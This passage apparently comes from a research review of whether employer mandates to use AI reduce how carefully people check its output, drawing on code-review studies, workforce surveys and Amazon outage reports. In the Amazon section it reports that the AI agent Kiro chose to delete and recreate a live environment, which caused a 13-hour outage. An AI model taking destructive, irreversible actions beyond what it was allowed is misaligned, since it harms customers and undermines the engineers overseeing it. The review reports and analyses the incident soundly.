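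The total number of faults may also have grown, even though reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and the company had more developers by the end.

Earlier research gives some reason to worry about the decline in human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites studies from before AI coding tools that link participation in review to later software quality. The link may be weaker where an AI reviewer reads nearly every change, and projects with more thorough review probably differed in other ways too. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

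### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta has the incident data that He and colleagues lacked. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The changes people merged also roughly doubled in length. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

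Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a human reviewer. One model estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, meaning a fault in the live service. A language model then reads the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it is safe. Automated tests must also pass. The limits depend on where the change came from. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5%, while AI-written changes of a type with a good record can qualify if they are in the safer half.

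RADAR, Meta's automated code review system, has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Meta selects changes for RADAR because they are unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review.

Selection alone can produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With that model, unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of flagged ones, even if the same people reviewed both. To compare human and automated review fairly, Meta would have to send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers.

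The results support the more modest claim that a company can identify many changes that cause little visible harm when no human reviews them. If reviewers spend the time they save on riskier changes, the detection rate for those changes could rise even as the overall share of changes reviewed falls. The reported incident figures do not show whether reviewers used the time this way.

AI reviewers do not necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, the maintainers, who decide what to merge, reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each one. An AI reviewer that leaves comments gives people more to read, whereas a system such as RADAR makes the decision for them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations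 to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### Copilot at Microsoft and elsewhere

Most studies of AI rollouts concern employers that encouraged the tools but had no documented mandate, and most measure output. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) covers 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025 and compares each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it, after adjusting for time spent in coding programs and web browsers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that engineers use Copilot more in weeks when the work suits it.

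Heilman and colleagues counted the reviews that engineers gave, to test whether people had written more code only by reviewing less. Reviews rose along with Copilot use. This is some evidence against the idea that using AI takes time away from checking, which is the unfavourable case in the incentive model. But the researchers did not measure how thorough the reviews were or what errors they caught, and the additional reviews may have been mostly silent approvals, as they were at the company with the doubling target.

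The researchers also counted the reviews that Copilot users did, not the reviews their code received. Engineers completed 70% more pull requests touching seven or more files in the weeks they used Copilot most, and pull requests that large are slow to read. The extra work fell on colleagues, but the researchers did not examine how those colleagues reviewed the large changes.

A study of a later Microsoft rollout includes even less information about checking. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who took up Claude Code or a similar version of Copilot in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The paper uses merged pull requests to measure output and notes that this may miss costs such as more complicated code. The researchers in both studies worked for Microsoft, which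 sells Copilot.

Older data suggest that human review does not always decline when companies adopt AI. *Impact of AI-tooling on the Engineering Workspace* (2024), by Chretien and Albarran of the software-analytics company Jellyfish, studied several companies that had introduced Copilot. Reviewers began writing longer and more comprehensive comments, while the number of pull requests they reviewed each week stayed the same. Copilot was then much less capable of writing whole changes on its own, and these reviewers evidently did not face a threefold increase in volume. Longer comments suggest more attention, but the study had no measure of whether reviewers found more mistakes.

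Salesforce has reported on how long people spend reviewing code, which is closer to a measure of how thoroughly they review it. Appajodu and Boyapati write in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at the company rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Yet the time people spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. They conclude that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with these changes.

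That is a reasonable interpretation, since a reviewer should normally need longer for more code. But AI tools may also have filled the largest pull requests with repetitive tests and configuration that people can safely skim. Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures for review time or missed errors, and their article promotes a review tool that Salesforce built to solve the problem.

Evidence from outside the big technology companies is thin. A public-sector evaluation of Copilot by Stray, Brandtzæg and others, cited by He and colleagues, found no significant change in productivity, but productivity is not a measure of how well developers checked the code. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, observed 22 developers at the German software company SAP for four days and measured how accurately they completed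 set tasks with and without Copilot. Accuracy matters more to a customer than the number of comments, but it depends on both the quality of the AI's suggestions and the developer's skill in checking them, so a developer can score well by correcting poor suggestions or by accepting good ones without looking.

### Reviewing AI agents in open-source projects

Open-source projects offer another comparison, because their review records are public and their maintainers mostly have no employer telling them to accept AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

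These figures are not directly comparable with the 68% human coverage at the company with the doubling target, because the two studies count reviews differently. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read and approved it. A closer comparison for the 16% is the company's rate of substantive reviews, about 21% of pull requests.

The low figure also has little to do with AI authorship. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. However, about 26% of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A maintainer who gives such an instruction may have studied the code closely or may only have seen the test fail. Duma and colleagues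 did not assess the quality of the reviews, so the similar participation rates do not show that people checked AI-written changes as carefully as human-written ones.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same public data to test whether people become less careful as they get used to AI agents. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

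In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell over the first half of 2025 while the rate for AI-written ones rose, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The AI-written changes were not getting shorter either. A reviewer's approvals were more closely related to how many AI changes they had already reviewed than to the date, which counts against the idea that the agents were improving for everyone at once.

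Yu and colleagues conclude that habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. Their argument is doubtful, because well-founded trust can also justify checking less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers read the code as carefully as before.

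Experience can also improve the code. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them, and so receive better pull requests than a newcomer does in the same week. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog, so some reviewers may have been short of time rather than complacent. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not check whether changes approved late in the period contained more faults than those approved at the start.

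## Surveys and interviews: what employees say about pressure and checking

Checking an AI-written contract or sales forecast rarely leaves a record like the one on a pull request, so for most jobs researchers have to ask employees how carefully they check. Researchers can also use surveys and interviews to learn who feels pressured to use AI, and why. They can't use them to measure what share of AI errors employees catch, because employees don't know about the errors they missed.

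### The claim that two thirds of employees don't check

The most widely quoted figure is that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. It comes from KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study that Nicole Gillespie and Steven Lockey of Melbourne Business School led in collaboration with KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), and 32,352 of them had jobs (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*).

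Employees who used AI reported how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. About 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The last two groups make up the 66%, which includes anyone who remembered doing it even once, such as a daily user who once pasted in a summary unread. HR Grapevine wrote that two thirds do not evaluate the output, which wrongly implies that all of them routinely skip the check.

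The answers to another question in the same survey look better. Of the employees who used AI, 56% said they verified the accuracy of its output most of the time or always before using it, 40% did so rarely or sometimes, and 4% never did. At least 22% must therefore usually verify AI output but also have relied on it unchecked at some point. That may be sensible when little is at stake, and the survey did not distinguish minor tasks, such as writing a birthday message, from important ones, such as preparing accounts. Still, it is worrying that 44% don't usually check, and KPMG warns that careless use may be more common than reported because people dislike admitting to it.

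In KPMG's survey, employees with AI training were more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63%, against 46% of those without training), but also more likely to say they regularly evaluated AI output critically (53% against 40%). Trained people use AI more, which gives them more opportunities to do both. KPMG still found a difference in complacent use after accounting for how often people used AI, and suggests that trained people may trust the tools too much.

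KPMG names pressure as a possible cause of complacent use. Almost half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in strain account for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. People under strain may check less, or people may feel strained because unchecked AI output has caused them problems.

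None of this measures the effect of a mandate. KPMG does not compare employees who had to use AI with those who could choose. Its fieldwork also ended more than two months before Shopify's memo, so the survey mostly describes work before the recent wave of mandates. Gillespie told HR Grapevine that people feel pressure to use the tools "just to keep up", but they can feel that pressure without an order from their employer.

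KPMG comes closest to such a comparison with a statistical model of what predicts AI use and critical evaluation. Employees used AI more often when their organisation had an AI strategy, encouraged AI use and helped them learn. The main predictors of critical evaluation were knowing more about AI, trusting it less and having seen it improve their work. KPMG does not list organisational support among them. Rules for responsible use predicted slightly more critical evaluation and slightly less frequent use. Encouragement may therefore get people to use AI more without changing how carefully they check it, although it could still have some effect on checking without being a main predictor.

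KPMG and the university do not appear to have published a newer wave of the survey. A 2026 KPMG paper for Australian employers seems to reuse the old answers, and it overstates them. It says that more than half of employees made mistakes by relying on AI output "without sufficient verification", but the original question was only whether they had made mistakes due to AI, which could include mistakes they missed despite checking.

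### Whether mandates cause workslop

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. The people who coined the term blame it partly on mandates. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, in which 53% said they had sent colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality at least some of the time. One in ten said this described half or more of the AI-generated work they sent, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions.

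Niederhoffer and colleagues conclude that workslop results from "unclear AI mandates and overwhelmed teams". To support the claim about mandates, they would need to show that the 41% of employees who received vague encouragement sent more workslop than everyone else. They mention an analysis of what predicts workslop but don't publish this comparison. The two percentages they report would be the same if employees with and without vague encouragement had sent equal amounts.

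Encouragement is also much weaker than a mandate. The 41% would include both an employee whose manager suggested trying a chatbot and one whose manager demanded daily use without explaining what for. The article's best evidence on mandates is a few comments from executives. One executive vice president complained that "'use of AI' is prized more than quality and effectiveness", the problem the incentive model describes. These comments show that some managers recognise the problem, but not how much workslop it produces.

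The evidence for the second half of the claim is a little better, because the respondents mainly blamed being stretched too thin. Employers had cut budgets, merged jobs and added tasks. An output target could put the same strain on employees, but so could a hiring freeze at a company with no AI policy.

People who felt competent with AI tools and in control of them were half as likely to create workslop. Niederhoffer and colleagues also write that trust in one's team "reduced workslop by 61%", but the survey can't establish that trust was the cause. Someone who sends careless work may lose colleagues' trust, and someone unhappy at work may answer both questions negatively. Robichaux is chief executive and Niederhoffer chief scientist of BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching. Their advice to build trust and a sense of control may be good, but it is close to what their company sells.

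Workslop is also an imperfect measure of checking. People who admit to sending poor work know it is poor, so they have in a sense checked it, while people who forward a false figure they believe is correct don't count as senders. Among recipients, 41% could recall a specific piece of workslop that had affected their work, but that figure leaves out any workslop they didn't notice. Lockey and Gillespie cite an earlier estimate by the same team that each case took the recipient almost two hours to resolve. The errors nobody noticed may do more harm than this lost time.

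### Who feels pressed and who gets help

For *Navigating AI in the Workplace*, SHRM surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026. Among entry-level and early-career workers, 45% felt pressure to use AI, more than at any other career stage. Workers said the pressure came from senior leadership (38%), themselves (37%) and their direct manager (36%). Only 15% said their workplace used negative consequences to push adoption, so workers often feel pressure without a threat of punishment.

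The answers differed greatly by rank:

| | Staff who manage nobody | Managers | Directors and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI's help | 34% | 50% | 63% |
| Say AI has raised what their employer expects of them | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| Heard from leaders about AI before it arrived | 33% | 55% | 74% |
| Trust senior leaders when they discuss AI | 47% | 65% | 80% |
| Hours a week saved by AI | 4 | 7 | 9 |
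| Hours a week spent correcting its output | 3 | not given | 6 |

Directors report the greatest rise in expectations, and also the most information and trust. Staff who manage nobody report a smaller rise, but two thirds of them don't recall hearing about AI before it arrived. Many early-career workers are in this group, so some of the people who feel the most pressure probably also get the least explanation. A survey question about pressure alone would not show this difference.

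The last row offers a rough test of whether people with higher expectations skimp on corrections. In a 40-hour week, staff who manage nobody would do 13.6 hours of work with AI's help and spend 3 hours correcting its output, equal to 22% of the AI-assisted hours. Directors would do 25.2 hours and spend 6 hours correcting, or 24%. Directors do not seem to spend less time on corrections relative to their AI use. However, these figures are rounded averages of people's own estimates, the two groups do different work, and correcting a known error is only one part of checking.

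SHRM also found that 65% of workers put moderate to significant effort into reviewing and editing AI output. Yet about 44% of those who use AI at work said their output included "AI slop" (poor AI-generated material), which suggests that many people pass on work they think is bad.

The polling company Gallup has better data on support, because it has surveyed the same people repeatedly. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses answers from more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week. Employees who received useful feedback from their managers were more likely to say the strategy was clear, so their answers about strategy may partly reflect good management in general.

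Frequent AI use was associated with more burnout when the strategy was unclear. The difference was small, at 0.115 standard deviations, and it fell to about 0.04 when the strategy was clear. For burnout, these estimates show the relationship weakening, although Makridis writes that a clear strategy tends to reverse it. For engagement, the relationship went from roughly zero to clearly positive with a clear strategy.

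Makridis reports no measure of checking, and KPMG reports no measure of mandates. Together, this result and KPMG's finding about strain therefore do not show that demanding AI use without explaining it exhausts people, who then stop checking, though each part is plausible. Frequent use without a clear strategy can also be voluntary, as when an employee likes a tool that the employer has never mentioned.

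Employer support may matter less when people choose to use AI. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms where use was voluntary. Developers planned to keep using AI if they found it useful, enjoyable and easy to use. Colleagues' expectations and organisational support made no significant difference. This fits the idea that a mandate mostly changes the behaviour of people who don't find the tools useful or pleasant, but the survey provides little evidence of how those people would check AI output.

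### How far to trust what employees report

In SHRM's survey, directors were much more likely than other staff to describe themselves as advanced or expert users of AI, but scores on an eight-question test were fairly similar at all levels. If people misjudge their knowledge of AI, they probably also misjudge how well they check its output.

Employees' answers also depend on memory. Few people keep a record of when they accept a paragraph without reading it closely, and they may remember the time this caused an embarrassing mistake much better than the many times it did not. They may also honestly remember a quick glance as verification. Asking employees exactly what they did to check one recent piece of work would probably produce better answers than asking how often they check in general.

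The organisations behind these surveys all have a commercial interest in the subject. KPMG advises companies on AI and helps fund Lockey's and Gillespie's work, SHRM sells a qualification in AI for personnel managers, and Gallup, where Makridis works, sells workplace surveys and advice. These interests may influence which questions they ask and which comparisons they publish, though they don't make the numbers wrong. They are also a reason for caution when a survey concludes that employers need more training or better management.

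Even if everyone answered honestly, employers with and without mandates would still differ in other ways. In KPMG's data, 85% of employees in information technology used AI at work, compared with fewer than half in healthcare and government, so a simple comparison could end up comparing programmers with nurses. However, KPMG found no differences between industries in complacent use after accounting for how often people used AI, so industry may not be the biggest difficulty.

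Layoffs could be a bigger one. In SHRM's survey, between 31% and 45% of workers, depending on the size of their organisation, said it had restructured in the previous 18 months. Of those who had been through a restructuring, 45% said their employer directly attributed it to AI. If a company cuts a team from ten people to seven and orders those who remain to use AI, they may check its output less because three colleagues have gone.

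When Makridis compared employees with one another, having a clear strategy improved the relationship between frequent AI use and engagement by 0.213 standard deviations. When he followed the same people over time, the figure fell to 0.064. More than two thirds of the apparent benefit may therefore come from lasting differences between people and their workplaces. Researchers studying mandates would likewise need to survey the same employees before and after their employer introduced one.

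### What developers complain about

Interviews and online discussions let people explain how a problem arises, but they can't show how common it is. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. They sorted the complaints into 15 categories, one of which covers AI tools or ways of working imposed on developers who had no meaningful choice. An AI tool assigned the categories, and one researcher checked every label and changed 234.

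The title comes from a developer whose employer was pushing teams to adopt the code editor Cursor. The developer conceded that such tools can generate code but said the result was turning into an endless stream of slop. Another described a team in which six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. Some reviewers felt they were the first to read the code because the person who submitted it had not. If they were right, submitters were no longer checking their own code, and counting reviews would not show this.

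Baltes and colleagues recommend letting developers decide when to use AI, to reduce the unchecked work that mandates produce, but the posts they studied can't show that this would help. They searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", which finds people who are already annoyed, and excluded a discussion about using AI successfully. They acknowledge the bias in the search phrase and make no claim about how common the complaints are. The posts also date from September 2025 or earlier, and coding tools have improved a lot since then.

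A survey of developers suggests that many still check AI output and find it tiring. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on usable answers from 415 people, mostly experienced developers contacted through open-source projects. Frequent AI users reported finishing tasks faster, but also having more code to review and a lasting mental burden from verifying output. One said AI gets them 70% of the way in minutes, but thoroughly reviewing its code can use up most of the time saved. Another described "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available".

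That expectation matters because a manager who sees only the first 70% may set a deadline on that basis, and the developer then has to find time for a thorough review elsewhere. Afroz and colleagues did not ask whether developers checked less when deadlines tightened. About 65% of frequent AI users and 63% of other developers reported exhaustion, so frequent use made little difference to how tired people felt.

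"Productivity Pressure Paradox," by Miller and colleagues, describes another response to pressure. In interviews, developers who felt too pressed by deadlines to learn the tool often went back to the methods they already knew. One described trying a tool, getting discouraged, and deciding to just get the work done. A developer who does this has no AI output to check, so pressure to produce more does not necessarily lead to careless use of AI.

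The infrequent users in these interviews typically used the coding assistant on only five or six days in eight weeks, although their company heavily promoted it. A strict usage quota would make people like them use it more, even if they hadn't had time to learn it, and that seems more likely to produce unchecked work. The interviews can't test this. They also can't show how the amount of pressure affects people, because the two developers in each pair had the same manager and still used AI very differently.

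### Developers who use AI only where they can check it

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that they decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. Deadlines and difficulty mattered less. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". The interviewees readily used it for page layouts, tests and forgotten syntax, and avoided it for business rules and decisions about how a system should fit together.

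Two of them described breaking this rule. One used AI to add Google Maps to a program without understanding how the connection worked, asked a colleague to review it, and still felt uneasy. The other let AI write a business rule for a financial project without knowing the rule well. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo operations.

The developer in the second case was one of three whose employers set deadlines that already assumed AI use, while the developer in the first case worked at a company that allowed AI without requiring it. This contrast is only limited evidence about the effect of pressure. Another of the three under pressure said he decided by how well he knew the task, so by his own account pressure had not made him give up the rule.

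Such accounts may be unreliable. Nearly all the interviewees said AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied it had happened to them. They may judge their own checking just as generously. Bastos and Ribeiro also recruited just 13 people, through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample can't represent junior developers in general. The finding still shows that inexperience doesn't always lead to blind trust. One junior developer at a company with structured AI training said that the more you study the tool, "the less faith you have in it", which supports the argument that learning makes trust more accurate.

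For employees who use AI only for work they can check, the effect of a mandate depends on how the employer words it. A developer who must make 200 queries a month can use them all on tasks that are easy to check, but one who must have AI write 80% of their code needs to be able to judge that much of it. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* ("How many big tech employees are being forced to use AI?", 2026) describes a department in Shenzhen with this 80% requirement, where falling short can hurt a programmer's quarterly review. A recent graduate who gave his name as Liu Ming had AI write about 92% of his code.

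### Errors left in on purpose

Huxiu also mentions an employee who had to produce work with AI and deliberately left its errors uncorrected, fearing that the AI would otherwise learn to do the job properly and the company would fire them. The article gives no name, employer or occupation, so this is only an anecdote. It is also unclear whether the errors stayed in the finished work or the employee only avoided teaching the tool.

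An animator in the same article, called Zhao Yang, had to make at least 40% of her images with AI and produce 18 AI-generated stickers a week, twice her previous workload. She trained an AI assistant to draw her characters reliably, and soon afterwards the company laid her off. It may have planned to do so anyway, but colleagues who saw this happen would have reason to fear the same outcome and help less with training the next tool.

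An employee who behaves like this has noticed the error, so a laboratory test would count it as detected. They could also truthfully tell KPMG that they always verify AI output. More training or time would not help, because they already know what is wrong. In the incentive model, *k*, the value of checking to the worker, becomes negative for any correction that might help to replace them.

Huxiu describes two other ways requirements to use AI can make it harder to correct its errors. An employee of the technology company Alibaba complained online that the department insisted on AI-generated analysis reports. The same prompt and data gave a different analysis each time, and when something went wrong, the employee couldn't edit the analysis and had to run the AI again. Elsewhere, people presented plans they had written themselves as AI-generated so that their managers would approve them. A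 manager who receives such plans will think the AI is better than it is and may see less need to check plans that AI did write.

Nobody appears to have measured how many employees deliberately leave AI errors in place. In KPMG's survey, 17% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had reduced job security, which suggests that a substantial minority could have a motive. Few would admit to leaving errors in if asked directly, but researchers could use a list experiment, a standard method for sensitive questions. Half the respondents would see four harmless habits, and the other half would see the same four plus leaving an AI error uncorrected on purpose. Respondents would say only how many apply to them, so nobody would have to confess to a particular habit. If the averages were 2.0 for the first group and 2.1 for the second, about 10% of employees would be leaving errors in on purpose.

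## Case reports: Amazon and the companies that build AI

Amazon's experience with AI coding tools is easier to check than anonymous anecdotes because journalists obtained internal notes and the company responded publicly. They agree on many of the events but disagree about what caused them.

### The usage target and the December outage

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In a November internal memo, Amazon encouraged its engineers to use Kiro and told them it did not plan to support additional third-party AI coding tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engineers could keep the third-party tools they already had.

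Employees told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Amazon also had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it was closely tracking how many did. The newspaper did not report when Amazon set the target.

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows AWS customers what they are spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service ran in. Employees said the AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier one small but "entirely foreseeable".

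Amazon published its own account on 20 February 2026, judging by Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had incorrectly set up a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company then required peer review for access to live systems.

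The two sides also disagree about the earlier outage, which three employees said involved an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later published a statement calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the incident was confined to an internal system, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

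Amazon's and the employees' explanations of the December outage can both be true. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it too, although few would probably try that first on a live service. Calling the outage user error also doesn't remove the concern that people may fail to stop a tool from doing something harmful.

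### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

On 2 March 2026, customers on Amazon's shopping site saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the site reportedly lost 120,000 orders. It lost another 6.3 million in a second outage on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the site's reliability. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their common features. The note also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back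 in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have removed it to hide an embarrassing finding or to correct a mistake.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

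An engineer who acts on wrong advice from an AI tool makes a commission error, whether the engineer or AI writes the code. Amazon's own statement is therefore the clearest evidence in the sequence that someone relied on faulty AI output at work. Amazon does not explain in the statement whether the engineer was in a hurry, trusted the tool too much, or had no practical way to know that the wiki was out of date.

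The Financial Times and Amazon also gave conflicting accounts of the company's response. The newspaper reported that, according to Treadwell's note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this to Fortune. In its published statement, Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Treadwell may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or a narrower rule than the newspaper understood, but neither has been confirmed.

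There is better evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened its rules for all kinds of code changes. Internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them, according to NDTV, which relied on Business Insider's reporting. Treadwell called such measures "controlled friction". Under a rule like this, nobody has to decide which changes count as AI-assisted. It would also have covered a change that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's bad advice.

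### The leaderboard and the October guidelines

Amazon's staff could also compare their AI use on a leaderboard called Kirorank, which scored them on their activity in Kiro. Some employees had AI agents do pointless tasks to raise their rank. Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon withdrew the leaderboard in May 2026.

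Amazon's announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected it was really ended because of cheating and cost. An Amazon spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Mediaweek that a group of employees had built the leaderboard and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". If employees built it, the leaderboard itself was not an AI mandate, since management did not impose it. But one employee admitted to cheating after being told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough.

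Tom's Hardware reported that some Amazon employees raised their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform that can start code deployments. Gaming a usage metric is usually more wasteful than dangerous, but an agent with access to live systems could break something while doing a pointless task. There is no report that this happened at Amazon.

It is also unclear whether AI use affected anyone's career. Amazon said usage figures would not count in performance evaluations, but employees suspected that managers watched the figures anyway (Fortune, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* repeats a report by The Information that managers tracked AI use with a system called Clarity and that the results did count. For the incentive model in the theory section, employees' beliefs matter more than the official policy, because someone who expects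 a reward for using AI will shift effort towards it whether or not the reward exists.

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* summarized it in its headline as "usage is not the goal". The memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), is more equivocal. Amazon's senior engineers call measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and prefer to judge people by long-term results. But they also say these measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and they want every engineer to start using AI in daily work as soon as possible.

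The guidance does give engineers an acceptable reason for not using AI. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that if the tools don't help with their work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and they should document why. Managers should look at the lightest users to learn what is stopping them, and at the heaviest users to see whether their results have grown along with their AI use. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that pushing people to delegate does most harm when they are good at a task and poor at checking AI, so a real right to decline could protect quality. The value of that right depends on what happens to engineers who decline. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the memo leaves open whether the measures affect formal reviews or promotions, and that Amazon has a target of more than 80% weekly use.

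The correlation that the senior engineers mention is weak evidence of how well teams check AI output. They attribute it partly to higher productivity on the teams that use AI most. They list the number of code reviews among the measures Amazon has used, and a reviewer can raise that number by approving changes quickly. A team could therefore do well on AI use, code changes and reviews while catching fewer errors.

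### Could the target have contributed to the outages?

Amazon's usage target contributed to an outage only if it led an engineer to work differently and that change let through an error the engineer would otherwise have caught or avoided.

| What would have to be true | December 2025 outage | March 2026 incident involving an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon was already pushing AI use | Partly documented: the company had promoted Kiro in November, but the start date of the 80% target is unclear | Documented by February reports of the target |
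| The engineer used AI, or gave it more freedom, because of that pressure | No evidence | No evidence |
| The engineer checked too little | Employees say the agent worked without intervention; Amazon blames permissions | Amazon says the engineer followed inaccurate advice, but not what checking the engineer did |
| Closer checking would have prevented the harm | Plausible, since Amazon added peer review afterwards | Plausible, if the engineer could have found the correct information |

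The second row is the weakest because no published account explains why the engineer in either case used an AI tool. Both engineers may have been enthusiasts who would have used one without any target.

The target was also easy to meet. A developer who asked an AI tool for one small test script each week would have counted towards the 80%, so nobody needed to let an agent change a live service to meet it. The broader pressure to use AI is a more plausible cause. One employee spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools, and an engineer who believes a manager is watching the figures may use AI for far more than the target requires.

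Staff cuts are another possible cause. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents because of the job cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. The December outage came between the two rounds, so fewer colleagues may have been available to review changes or notice a badly configured role. Even with Amazon's internal records, it would be hard to separate the effects of AI from those of layoffs, because chief executive Andy Jassy had said in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people.

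Counting the incidents that involved AI isn't enough to tell whether AI makes incidents more likely. Once most developers use AI every week, it will play some part in many outages even if it doesn't increase the risk of one. Amazon made a version of this argument when it called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

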